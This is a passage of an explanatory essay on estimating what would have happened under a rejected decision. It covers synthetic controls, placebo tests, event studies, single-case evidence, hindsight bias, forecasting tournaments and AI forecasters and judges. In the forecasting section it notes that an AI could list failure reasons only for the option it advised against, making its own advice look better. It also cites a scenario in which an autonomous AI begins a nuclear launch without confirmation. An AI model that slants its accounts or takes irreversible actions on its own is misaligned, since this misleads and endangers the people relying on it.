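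The method assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome happened to the company alone. If it also hired a famous chief executive in the year of the vote, the 3 million includes whatever that person achieved. For the same reason, Abadie recommends removing any donor that suffered a large shock of its own. But an app that went bankrupt because consumers stopped paying should be kept, since the same might have happened to the app company. Leaving it out would make staying with consumers look safer than it was. Finally, the method assumes that the decision had no effect before its recorded date. If the sales team began approaching employers a year before the vote, the analyst should move the date back.

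### Carrying on as before

The donors in this example carried on selling to consumers, so the 3 million gap is the difference between changing strategy and carrying on as before. That is the right comparison only if the board's rejected alternative was to carry on as before. Suppose instead that its second choice was to keep selling to consumers and launch the app abroad, which would have brought in revenue of 17 million. The switch then brought in 2 million less than the rejected option, but the analyst would still calculate a gap of 3 million because neither donor went abroad.

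To estimate the revenue from going abroad, the analyst needs different donors, apps that resembled the company before the vote and then launched abroad at about the same time. The ordinary method estimates only the result without the change, because the company's result with the change is already known. Here, the new donors' revenue would include the effect of launching abroad on them, so the analyst must also assume that the company would have gained as much. Holland warned that an average effect may be wrong for a single case. A pool that mixes apps that went abroad with apps that stayed at home is worse, because its average corresponds to no option the board considered.

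### California's tobacco programme

The best-known application of synthetic controls is Abadie and colleagues' study of Proposition 99, which California's voters passed in November 1988. The measure raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and funded health programmes and an anti-smoking media campaign. Many towns then restricted smoking indoors.

The researchers had cigarette sales per person for each state from 1970 to 2000, including 19 years before the programme took effect. They excluded four states that introduced their own programmes, seven that raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia, which left 38 states as the donor pool. The synthetic California was a weighted average of only five of them: Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%). In 1988 Californians bought 90 packs each, compared with 92 in the synthetic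 California and an average of 114 in the 38 states.

After 1988, cigarette sales fell much faster in California than in its synthetic counterpart. The gap averaged almost 20 packs per person a year from 1989 to 2000, a reduction of about 25%, and had reached about 26 packs by 2000. Fichtenberg and Glantz had earlier used a regression to estimate the effect at 14 packs by 1997, compared with 24 from the synthetic control. Part of the difference probably arose because the regression compared California with the rest of the country, including states that had adopted similar laws.

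Spillovers could have biased the estimate in either direction. It was too low if anti-smoking feeling spread from California to the donor states, and too high if Californians bought more smuggled cigarettes. The estimate also compares the whole package with no large programme, so a legislator who wanted the tax without the media campaign could not have used it to judge which plan was better.

### The placebo test

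No synthetic control tracks its target perfectly, so some gap would appear even if a decision had no effect. The usual standard errors are little help because they measure sampling error, but the sales data cover every state and the uncertainty is about how well the synthetic control represents California without the programme. Abadie and colleagues used a placebo test instead. They pretended that each of the 38 donor states in turn had adopted the programme in 1988, moved California into the donor pool and estimated the effect in the same way.

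Some states were impossible to match. New Hampshire had the highest sales in the donor pool in every year before the programme, so no average of other states could reach its level, and a large gap there after 1988 means little. The researchers therefore divided each state's average squared gap after the programme by its average squared gap before it. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states.

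The p-value is the share of all units, including the deciding unit, whose ratio is at least as high as the deciding unit's. For California it is 1/39, or 0.026. With J donors it can never be lower than 1/(J + 1), because the count always includes the deciding unit. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) gives a short proof. If the decision had no effect and the deciding unit was picked at random, that unit is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. It comes first with probability 1/(J + 1), and no result can be more extreme than first place.

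With two donors, the app company could not get a p-value below 1/3 even if its revenue had reached 150 million instead of 15 million. It would need 19 donors to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) compensates for a small donor pool by adding placebo dates, which are earlier dates on which the researcher pretends the decision was made. These lower the minimum possible p-value, but tests on neighbouring dates reuse much of the same data, so ten placebo dates are weaker evidence than ten more companies would be.

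Researchers can sometimes find enough donors for a single organisation. *Getting Explicit Instruction Right* (2025) applies the method to one Australian school, Charlestown South, that changed how it taught. The researchers could run placebo tests on 108 other schools, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/109, or 0.009. They had so many donors because Australian schools sit the same national tests. Budgeting apps have no equivalent of these tests, and most private companies do not publish their revenue.

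### When the deciding company is unlike the donors

Companies do not change strategy at random, so the placebo test cannot be justified by random assignment. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals*, show that the test is valid if the prediction errors are exchangeable, meaning that if the decision had no effect, the deciding unit would be no harder to predict than any donor. The analyst must also treat every unit alike, which includes keeping the deciding unit in the pool for the placebo runs and not dropping donors because they fit badly. Liu and Xu's proof does not cover the versions of the test that Abadie and colleagues also reported after dropping poorly fitting states, but it does cover the ratio test if the errors are exchangeable.

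Liu and Xu show what can go wrong with a hypothetical case in which one influence on cigarette sales affects only California and the programme does nothing. They use difference-in-differences, a simpler method that compares California's change with the average change in the other states. California's error is 38 times as large as any other state's. It therefore always ranks first among the 39 states, and the test always gives a p-value of 1/39 even though the programme has no effect.

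Their simulations show that synthetic controls can perform badly in a similar situation. They generated 1,000 sets of data with 39 units and 40 past periods, and calculated intervals meant to contain the true effect at least 90% of the time. The intervals contained it about 90% of the time when the treated unit resembled the donors. When the treated unit was much more sensitive to a drifting influence than any donor, the synthetic control's intervals contained the true effect only 21% of the time, compared with 88% for a model that estimated the drifting influence directly.

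This is a serious problem for strategy decisions, because boards tend to change course when they expect their company's future to differ from that of its peers. If the app company's board voted to switch because its consumers were older and had begun to leave, the donors' revenue is a poor guide to what the company's revenue would have been had it not switched. The analyst can check how well the method predicts the company's revenue in the few years before the vote. Repeated failures are a reason to distrust the method, but accurate predictions offer only limited reassurance, since the company may have resembled the donors until the year of the vote and then diverged for reasons of its own.

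Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, measures how well an estimated effect holds up when the synthetic control fits imperfectly. The analyst fits the weights on the early part of the period before the decision and uses the later part to see how the unit drifts away from its synthetic control. If the drift is steady, the analyst can project it forward and subtract it. But the drift may speed up or slow down, so Spruk calculates how much its rate would have to change before the estimated effect could be zero. The placebo units show how much that rate normally changes.

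Spruk applied this to three classic studies. The estimated effect of German reunification survives more bending than any placebo country shows, although the margin shrinks when the check leaves out the last year before reunification. The estimated effect of terrorism on the Basque economy survives as much bending as most placebos show. The California result, the method's most famous example, holds only under a restriction that most placebo states violate. California's tobacco programme may still have cut smoking by 25%, but that conclusion needs a stronger assumption than one would infer from its p-value of 0.026. A company with a shorter record and fewer donors would probably need an even stronger assumption.

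### A close fit can mislead

The synthetic control now has many versions, and an analyst who tries several will be tempted to keep the one that fits the past best. Pickett and colleagues tested whether choosing this way works. They simulated data based on figures for part-time work around 1982, when Alaska began paying residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. They created eight kinds of data, with 1,000 sets of each, and added an effect of known size so that they could compare each method's error with how closely it had fitted the past.

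When nine methods were ranked from smallest error to largest, the one with the closest fit came first more often than it came in any other place, but its third most common place was last. The method with the second-closest fit came first more often than the closest-fitting one did, and rarely came last. For some methods, fit was almost unrelated to error. A very close fit may only mean that the method has copied chance movements that will not happen again. A close fit therefore does not show which version of a synthetic control is right, though a poor fit is still a good reason to reject one.

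Pickett and colleagues also found that technical settings can affect the results. Two popular programs for the method, written for the statistical packages R and Stata, set the importance of each feature differently by default. Stata's default produced clearly larger errors in several of the simulations where the treated state differed from the donors. When a feature consists of shares that add up to 100%, such as the shares of workers in five industries, analysts usually leave one category out. In the standard method, changing which categories they left out moved the estimate by between 5% and 55% of the outcome's standard deviation.

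Matching on features other than the past outcome can reduce the error substantially, though some believe these features are unnecessary. In simulations of the standard method, leaving them out improved the fit 36% of the time, but reduced the error only slightly in those cases. In the other 64%, including them improved the fit and reduced the error substantially. The app company therefore has a reason to match on price and number of users as well as revenue, even if revenue alone gives a slightly better fit.

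These results leave an analyst much freedom to choose an answer, and someone who has to defend the AI's advice, or wants to discredit it, may use that freedom. The company can guard against this because the weights depend only on data from before the decision. Abadie suggests calculating and publishing them before the outcomes are known. The board could put the donor pool, the features and the weights in the same file as the AI's forecasts on the day of the vote. Three years later, the analyst would only need to look up the donors' revenue.

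### What share prices add

For publicly traded companies, the usual tool is the event study, which measures how the share price reacts to an announcement. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) found that 305 articles published in two leading finance journals from 2010 to 2025 refer to the method.

Suppose the app company is listed, is worth 50 million dollars, and usually rises by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. On the day it announces its new strategy, the market rises by 1% and its shares rise by 5.2%. The analyst expected 1.2%, so the "abnormal return" is 4%, or 2 million dollars. The expected 1.2% is an estimate of the counterfactual return, the one the shares would have had that day without the announcement.

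The calculation depends on the figure of 1.2. If the shares really move by 1.5% for every 1% in the market, the abnormal return is wrong by 0.3 percentage points on a day when the market moves by 1%, which hardly matters. On a day when the market moves by 6%, the error is 1.8 points, almost half of the supposed effect. Such errors accumulate over months or years. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu show that the standard method is reliable over short windows if the events fall at random times, because the errors then tend to cancel out across many events. It is unreliable for long windows, volatile periods, and events that tend to occur in particular market conditions.

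One proposed method is to build a synthetic control from other companies' shares, using a portfolio whose returns matched the company's before the announcement. Applying this method changed some published findings. One study had found that firms connected to the incoming Treasury Secretary gained a great deal when his appointment was announced during the 2008 financial crisis. The market moved by more than 6% on several of the days studied, and the estimated gains disappeared when synthetic methods were used. But when companies joined the S&P 500 share index, the estimated immediate price reaction was much the same with or without a synthetic control.

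A single announcement is a weak basis for either method. Courts use single-company estimates to set damages, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu regard them as case studies and prefer averages over many companies. With only one company, errors and the effects of unrelated news on the same day can't be averaged out across events.

Even when measured perfectly, investors' reaction shows only what they expect. It comes within days of the vote, before the company has sold anything to an employer, so it cannot reflect actual revenue over the next three years. It is closer to evidence of how good the decision was when it was made, as judged by people who may know less than the board.

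The reaction also depends on what investors expected beforehand. Suppose they think the company is worth 60 million if it sells to employers and 50 million if it stays with consumers. If they already gave the switch an 80% chance, the company was worth 58 million before the announcement and gains only 2 million, although investors value the switch at 10 million more than staying. Because the price before the announcement reflects a mixture of everything the company might have done, the reaction does not compare the chosen option with one rejected alternative, unless investors knew that these were the only two options and how likely each was.

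Following the share price for three years would capture the actual results, but the method is weakest over such long periods. Some studies have found that companies lose value for years after buying another company, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that these estimates depend heavily on the model used. They checked the models against close contests between bidders for the same target, where the losing bidders show roughly what would have happened to the winner without the purchase. The standard models did badly against this benchmark, and the results gave only weak support to the synthetic methods. For long-run effects, they recommend finding such near-ties instead of relying on a model. But a board that votes to change its strategy rarely has a rival that tried to make the same change and was narrowly prevented.

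### The payments software

The payments company has a harder task than the app company. It wants to know how many hours of outage it would have had if it had tidied its single program instead of splitting it. The analyst needs a donor pool of companies with similar programs, traffic and numbers of outages, whose engineers count outages in the same way. Companies seldom share such records. Two payment programs may also fail for different reasons, one because of its database and the other because of a bank it connects to. Even if their outage figures matched for a year or two, there would be little reason to expect them to keep matching.

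A long series is also hard to get. Annual figures would give only a handful of points, and the company may have had a different program in earlier years. Weekly figures would give hundreds of points, but most would be zero. The outages that matter are rare and large. A single nine-hour outage is about a quarter of the 35 hours in our example and could make either design look better.

Even if the analyst finds donors that left their programs alone, comparing with them can show only that splitting saved 25 hours over doing nothing. To find out that tidying would have saved 5 hours more, the analyst would need donors that tidied their programs in the same period. These donors are the hardest to find, because companies rarely announce that they have tidied their software, though they may announce that they have rebuilt it.

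The split also involves many decisions at once. The company forms new teams, changes its testing, moves to new servers and perhaps gives an AI agent much of the coding. *Long-term health and human capital effects of massive investments in public health and education* (Mellace and Spruk, 2026) has the same problem on a much larger scale, because Cuba launched a national health service and a mass literacy campaign in the same year, 1961. Using data on 21 countries, the paper estimates that infant mortality fell by 15% to 29% compared with a synthetic Cuba and that average schooling rose by 1.5 to 2 years. It attributes these changes to the reforms jointly, because the method cannot separate the effects of two reforms that began together. More data on other countries would help only if some of them had adopted one reform without the other. Similarly, if a payments company had fewer outages after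 its split, most of the benefit might have come from better testing, which it could have introduced while keeping the single program.

The company may be able to make a narrower comparison within its own software. If it moves refunds to a separate service in March and leaves payouts in the old program until September, then between those months payouts and the other parts still in the old program can serve as donors for refunds. All these parts share engineers, customers and a definition of an outage. Failed requests per day would also give a longer and smoother series than hours of outage. But the parts affect each other. Engineers who are busy moving refunds may neglect payouts, and a fault in the new refund service may bring down the old program. The donors are also still unchanged, so this again compares splitting with carrying on as before. To compare splitting with tidying, the company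 would have to tidy some of the remaining parts in the same months, which means carrying out some of the option it rejected.

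## Expert judgment of what would have happened

The payments company may find no comparable companies to use as donors, but its engineers know why its software fails. A comparison between companies uses only each company's total hours of outage, whereas an engineer can read the record of a failure, find the fault that started it, and judge whether that fault would also have stopped payments in a tidied version of the single program. People often explain single events this way, without a second case to compare. Cartwright's *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case* mentions the investigators who concluded that a failed seal in a rocket booster had destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. NASA trusted that conclusion enough to redesign the boosters and fly again.

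### Evidence from inside the case

Cartwright calls evidence about one identified case individualised. She calls evidence from a randomised trial anonymous and compares it to a "Where's Wally?" picture, because a trial can show that splitting caused some of the successes but not which ones.

Some individualised evidence is indirect, meaning it rules out other causes. If outages fell and nothing except the split could have caused the fall, then the split caused it. That conclusion needs no further assumptions, but investigators can rarely be sure they have thought of every other possible cause.

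Direct evidence concerns the causal process itself. Cartwright imagines swallowing a poison that few people survive, taking an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting) and recovering. The vomiting is an intermediate step between the drug and the recovery. The drug could work only because she took it before her stomach had absorbed much of the poison, a condition she calls a support factor. The vomit contained a lot of poison, which is a symptom of the drug having caused the recovery. The character of the effect also fits, since the timing was right and she suffered only as much as the remaining poison would explain. She had taken no antidote and had not built up resistance through smaller doses, which rules out two rival causes.

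To find out what to look for in a new case, Cartwright works backwards from the outcome, one stage at a time. Each stage has an equation of the form

outcome = α × cause + W,

where α stands for the support factors and W for everything else that affects the outcome. If α is zero, the cause does nothing, however much of it there is. Her simplified example is California's attempt in 1996 to repeat Tennessee's success with smaller school classes. In her version, Tennessee had trained teachers and spare classrooms, whereas California hurried the change through without enough of either, and learning did not improve across the state. Similarly, a company that has read about a rival's successful split needs to check whether it has what made the rival's split work.

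For the payments company, the traces might look like this.

| Kind of evidence | Suggests that splitting reduced outages | Suggests that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | When refunds failed, customers could still pay | When refunds failed, payments stopped too |
| Support factor | Each service has its own database | All the services still share one database |
| Symptom | Engineers repaired and restarted one service while the others ran | Engineers had to restart everything after each fault |
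| Character of the effect | Outages fell as each part moved out, mostly those that began in that part | Outages fell before the first service went live |
| Rival causes | Traffic, testing and servers stayed the same | Better testing began in the same month |

Reviewers must then weigh these traces. According to Cartwright, the weight of a trace depends on how strongly it bears on the conclusion, how sure we are of that connection, and whether the trace is real. A shared database is strong evidence, because engineers know exactly how its failure would stop every service. A fall in outages at the right time is weaker evidence, because many other things that month could have caused it. There is no formula for adding up the traces. Cartwright replies that trials also need judgment without fixed rules, for instance about whether people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

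### Splitting helped, but tidying might have helped more

Cartwright's method is designed to find out whether an action contributed to an outcome, but the board wants to know whether splitting did better than tidying. Every row of the table could favour splitting even if tidying would have done better. Suppose a fault in the refund code brings down the refund service, but customers can still pay because of the split. If the engineers would have removed that fault while tidying, customers could have kept paying without the split too.

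The reviewers therefore also need to work out a chain of causes for the option the company didn't carry out. Suppose they find in the logs that broken connections between services caused 9 of the company's 35 hours of outage. A single program has no such connections to break. Bank failures and other faults that would have stopped payments in either design caused the other 26 hours. The reviewers also find 11 hours when refunds or payouts were down but customers could still pay, because of faults that would have stopped payments too in the old program.

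If tidying had removed none of those faults, the company would have had 26 + 11 = 37 hours of outage, so splitting saved 2 hours. If tidying had removed all of them, it would have had 26 hours, so splitting added 9. If tidying had removed the faults behind 7 of the 11 hours, it would have had 30 hours, so splitting added 5. The traces are fairly good evidence for the 9 hours and the 11 hours, but the answer depends on how many faults the cancelled tidying project would have fixed.

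The engineers can make some progress by checking whether each piece of faulty code was on the list of things to rewrite, and by running some of the recorded requests through the old program. But the logs contain nothing about new faults that the tidying would have introduced, so even 37 hours is not an upper limit.

The app company's reviewers have less evidence. Signed contracts show how much of the company's revenue came from employers, and cancellation surveys from before the vote show why consumers were leaving. To estimate what consumer revenue would have been three years later, the reviewers have to guess what rivals would have charged, which features the company would have built and whether users would have liked them. Individualised evidence is most useful where the causal chain is short and leaves records at each step, which is true of many software failures but few changes of strategy.

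### What makes an alternative history credible

The political scientist James Fearon noticed that historians were already testing explanations against imagined outcomes without clear standards. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, summarises the criteria Fearon proposed. The antecedent, or changed starting point, should be plausible, as little else as possible should change, and accepted causal reasoning should lead from the antecedent to the conclusion.

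For the payments company, an antecedent is plausible if the company could really have chosen it. If tidying needed eight engineers for a year and five of them had already resigned, a review that compares the split with a full year of tidying is comparing it with something the company could not have done.

Under the rule about minimal changes, the reviewers must keep the traffic, the bank failures and the management the same. They still have to change whatever followed from the decision, so they assume the company never hired specialists to run the new services. If a defender of the split claims that management would have cut the tidying budget after six months, that second change to history needs its own evidence, such as a record of management cutting similar projects.

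Causal reasoning is accepted if engineers on both sides would agree with each step. For example, they would probably all agree that a program that runs out of memory stops everything running inside it, but they would be less likely to agree that tidier code makes engineers happier and that happier engineers make fewer mistakes.

These criteria can eliminate bad arguments, but several conflicting histories may still satisfy them. A small detail in the antecedent can also determine the result. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm. One of Maggetti's own scenarios replaces him with an autonomous AI, which begins a launch sequence. This AI treats even one missile as a threat to the country's existence and acts before radar can confirm the attack. An AI that had to wait for the radar would have found no missiles. "If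 an AI had been in charge" therefore describes at least two different histories, just as "if we had tidied the program" does.

### Judging after the result is known

Reviewers usually know how the decision turned out, and that knowledge changes what they think was likely. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average. Others were told that the British had won and asked to judge from the rest of the account how likely this had been, and they gave an average of 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38% on average, compared with 21% among those who were not told an outcome. Asking students to answer as if they did not know the outcome did not remove this effect.

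Hindsight bias affects judgments of how likely a result was, while outcome bias affects judgments of the decision itself. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described decisions and their results to students. In one case, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Success would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students knew everything relevant that the surgeon had known, yet they rated the decision higher if the patient lived. Students who were asked whether the outcome should affect their ratings said it should not, but their ratings still depended on it.

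Some of the decisions were gambles in which the students also learned what the rejected option would have paid. They rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the rejected option had turned out badly. So even if the app company's board could learn exactly what staying with consumers would have earned, knowing this would make it harder to judge fairly how good the decision was when the board made it.

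A company can reduce this problem by giving the two questions to different people. Those who judge the quality of the decision need only the files from before the vote, so they don't have to know what happened next. Those who estimate realised advantage need the incident logs, but they can assess each incident without knowing the year's total or whether the board considers the split a success.

Knowing the outcome also affects which alternatives people think of. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) reviews experiments about a man who takes an unusual route home and is hit by a drunk driver. People name the drunk driver as the cause, but when they imagine how the accident might not have happened, they tend to imagine the man taking his usual route. They also imagine changing actions more readily than failures to act. They expect an investor who loses money by switching shares to feel more regret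 than one who loses money by keeping them.

After a nine-hour outage, the payments company's staff will therefore probably think "if only we hadn't split the program" more readily than they would have thought "if only we had split it" after an equally long outage in the old program. Byrne also describes a runner who loses a race because of a painkiller's side effects. People saw the painkiller as more of a cause if an alternative without side effects was available, and less of one if the alternative had the same side effects. Similarly, a reviewer who imagines only a tidying project that goes smoothly will blame the split too much.

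### Experts whose theories fill the gap

Experts have these problems too, because they fill gaps in the evidence with their theories. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that conservatives thought it probably would have, and liberals thought it probably would not. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used in a questionnaire to measure it.

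Both sides agreed that Reagan had nearly died when a gunman shot him in 1981, so they could easily imagine a world without his presidency, but they disagreed about what would have followed. Fearon's requirement of accepted causal reasoning is hardest to meet in this situation, because each side accepts different reasoning. Some engineers think that large single programs always decay and others think that networks always fail, and both groups may regard their account of the tidied program as fact.

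In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked specialists in world politics about "close calls", moments when history might easily have gone differently. Specialists who liked general laws and settled explanations were more likely to reject close calls that would have undermined their own theories. For example, a specialist who believes that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious has a reason to doubt that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly became a war.

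One possible remedy is to ask about specific ways the alternative could have happened. Tetlock and Lebow tried this by dividing the missile crisis's possible violent endings into more specific ones. Specialists gave these endings a higher total probability when they judged them separately than when they judged them together. This made the specialists more open to other histories but less consistent, because their probabilities could add up to more than 100%.

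The same thing could happen at the payments company. An engineer might put the chance that tidying would have failed at 30%. If asked separately about the main reason for a failure, the same engineer might say 20% for the loss of a key colleague, 20% for a budget cut and 15% for a botched rewrite, for a total of 55%. An AI can list fifty such reasons in a few seconds. If it does this only for the option it advised against, that option will look worse even though no one has learned anything new. Reviewers should list the reasons for failure in equal detail for both options and check that the probabilities for each option add up to its overall chance of failure.

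An expert whose forecast fails can also defend the theory behind it with another counterfactual. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two common defences: the predicted event almost happened, or it will still happen eventually. Someone who predicted that the split would end outages can always say that it would have done so with another six months of work. Tournaments make such excuses harder to sustain by publishing probabilities and scores over many rounds, but in the real world they can score only forecasts about what happened.

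Reviewers who are new to the case may be quicker to see that an old explanation has failed. Tetlock repeats a remark by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, that the first analysts to recognise the collapse of East Germany had only recently begun to study the country. Though anecdotal, this is a reason to include at least one engineer who took no part in the original argument.

### Scoring judgments in worlds that can be rerun

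To test how well people or models make counterfactual judgments, a researcher needs questions with known answers. A computer game can provide them, because the researcher can return to a saved position, change one thing and let the game continue. This section covers simulation only as a test of judgment, and the later section on simulated alternatives covers its use as evidence about a real decision.

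IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, funded a programme to find more accurate ways of judging what would have happened. When analysts review an intelligence failure, they often conclude that a different method would have prevented it, and that conclusion becomes a lesson for the future. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on how often such conclusions are right. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave July 2018 as the programme's planned start.

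Nobody can rerun real history, so hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations, according to IARPA. Several research teams developed methods and competed. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who works with Tetlock, told Luckbox magazine in *The Superforecasters* that she and Tetlock had entered with some of the "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier IARPA tournament.

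*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a conference poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), reports the most detailed result on teams. Participants trained on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego, the card game Hanabi and a traffic model. Teams of three then spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. They studied what had happened in the original run and in similar cases, drew a causal model with at least five factors, and made a forecast, which they revised after discussing their disagreements.

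Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the members' answers. The best method averaged each member's earlier forecasts with their final one, which reduced the error score by 0.0066 compared with a simple average of final forecasts. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about factual outcomes increased the error by 0.0019. Both differences are tiny, and the comparison covered only ways of combining answers, so it does not show whether 12 hours of structured analysis works better than an ordinary discussion.

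Other published results are scarce. Charles River Analytics valued its team's project at $4.5 million in *The "What If" Continuum*. The team's paper, *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021), presents a five-stage process and five versions of it for different challenges, but its abstract gives no accuracy figures. IARPA says that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past. The few published figures are not enough for a company to choose a review method.

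### Forked games for AI forecasters

A more recent test, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), measures how well AI models forecast events in Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60, about 300 lines of text with maps, and forecasts events up to 210 turns later. For example, it may estimate the probability that a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The game then continues, and the forecasts are compared with what happens.

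For questions about interventions, the researchers copy the saved game, change something and let the copy continue. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. Both are interventions in the strict sense, because the researchers impose the change instead of looking for civilisations that became republics by themselves.

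All nine models in the comparison had a positive average "intervention gain", ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Each model makes one forecast without knowing about the change and another after learning of it, and the gain is positive if the second forecast is closer to what happened in the changed game. The gain does not measure whether the model knew which intervention was better.

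Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 40% chance of having more than 1,000 gold at turn 90, and raises this to 55% after learning about an extra 500 gold. If the civilisation then passes 1,000, the model has a positive gain on that question. But it may have done little more than add 500 to its estimate. It did not have to compare the gold with another use of the turn, such as changing the government, or estimate how much better one choice was, so a model could have a positive gain for both options and still recommend the worse one.

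Lee and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a conditional question alone changed the answers. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 when an "if" clause described no real change, and 0.360 with the real change of government.

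The placebo wording therefore made almost no difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the content of the intervention. But its score with the real change was much worse than 0.169, and worse than if it had answered 50% every time. The gain could still be positive if the new government made the game much harder to predict, so that the model's forecast moved in the right direction but remained poor. Lee and colleagues do not say whether that is the reason. Either way, an adviser that updates in the right direction may still give probabilities too inaccurate to act on.

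More distant events were harder to forecast, even without interventions. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Forecasting real politics seems no easier. Tetlock reports that experts looking five years ahead barely beat chance, and that those who did beat it were no better than simple extrapolation. The app company's reviewers have one advantage over forecasters, because they know what happened to interest rates and advertising prices during the three years and can use those facts to judge how the other option would have turned out.

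ForecastBench-Sim's forecasters see only the report from turn 60, so their task resembles the board's on the day of the vote and does not test how well they use knowledge of what happened afterwards. FOCUS participants could study the original run before judging the alternative, as company reviewers do. Hindsight bias can affect such judgments, but not forecasts made from turn 60.

The human part of ForecastBench-Sim was also very small, with ten people answering 24 questions about two games. Their combined forecasts scored 0.154, where lower is better, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have got by giving every possible answer equal probability. Lee and colleagues treat this as a check that people can do the task and draw no conclusion about whether models are better. They also describe the intervention tests as demonstrations. Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow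 set routines, whereas the app company's rivals can change their strategy in response to what it does.

### When an AI is the judge

A company could ask an AI, instead of experts, which option would have done better. To test such a judge, researchers usually compare its choices with those of experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it, so newer models do not necessarily agree with experts more often.

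Studies of business strategy have found somewhat more agreement between language models and experts. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had both rank business models. One study used 60 AI-written business models, and the other used 60 competition entries. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined evaluations from different language models and prompts, the rankings tended to resemble those of the experts.

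Agreement of this kind is useful if a company wants a cheap substitute for an expert panel. It provides no evidence about how the untried option would have turned out, because the experts did not see that outcome either. Suppose experts pick the better of two options in 70 out of 100 decisions, and an AI agrees with them in 80. The AI is right in only 50 decisions if the experts are right in all 20 disagreements, and in 90 if they are wrong in all 20. An AI with an 80% agreement rate could therefore be much worse or much better than the experts. For real strategies, the experts' own accuracy is also unknown.

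Experts and AIs may also agree because they share a mistake. Companies that split up their software successfully are more likely to write about it, and both engineers and language models learn from those articles. Maggetti asked three chatbots short questions to check the Petrov scenario and a similar one about the Chernobyl disaster, and concluded that their answers largely supported the scenarios. The chatbots had probably learned from many of the same accounts of these events, so their agreement adds little to those accounts.

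An organiser could reward forecasters for predicting what a separate panel of good forecasters will say about a question that can never be settled. This gives both groups a reason to think carefully, and the results can show what informed people think. But if both groups believe that large programs always decay, they will predict each other very well and may both be wrong.

### When an AI explains the other option

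An AI that recommends A can also tell the board what would have happened under B, and people find such explanations persuasive. Byrne describes experiments with a well-known problem about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option, but when the same options are described in terms of deaths, most choose the gamble.

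After participants had made the usual choice, about a fifth to a quarter switched when they learned that an AI recommended the opposite, compared with about half when a human expert did. When the AI added a counterfactual explanation, for example that in previous cases the outcome would have been worse if people had chosen A, between about a third and nearly half switched. A causal explanation, that in previous cases the outcome had been good because people chose B, did not seem to increase switching in this way.

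Both programmes save 200 people on average, so by that measure the participants who switched did not make a better choice. The explanation also gave them no way to check what would have happened in the earlier cases. The causal explanation was the less persuasive of the two, although it at least mentions outcomes that someone could have recorded. Byrne suggests that counterfactuals help people think through possibilities they had not considered, such as the 400 deaths under programme A. That may be a benefit, but counterfactuals could support a bad recommendation equally well.

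People are also poor judges of whether an explanation helps them. In other experiments that Byrne reviews, people saw an AI's decisions with explanations and then tried to predict its decisions in new cases. Counterfactual and causal explanations improved their predictions equally compared with no explanation, but people tended to rate the counterfactual ones as more helpful.

The app company's board may therefore be more likely to accept the AI's advice if it reads that similar companies "would have lost half their revenue" by staying with consumers. Before giving that claim any weight, the board should ask which companies these were and how the AI arrived at the figure. It can also ask the AI to write an equally detailed case for staying. If the directors record their preferences before reading either case, the company can later see which of them changed their minds.

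## Simulated alternatives

An AI may use a simulation to estimate for the board what the app company would have earned from consumers. The simulation models the company and its market, so someone can change the decision and see what follows. Unlike the simulated games used to score forecasters, it serves as evidence about a real decision.

### Infer, change, run

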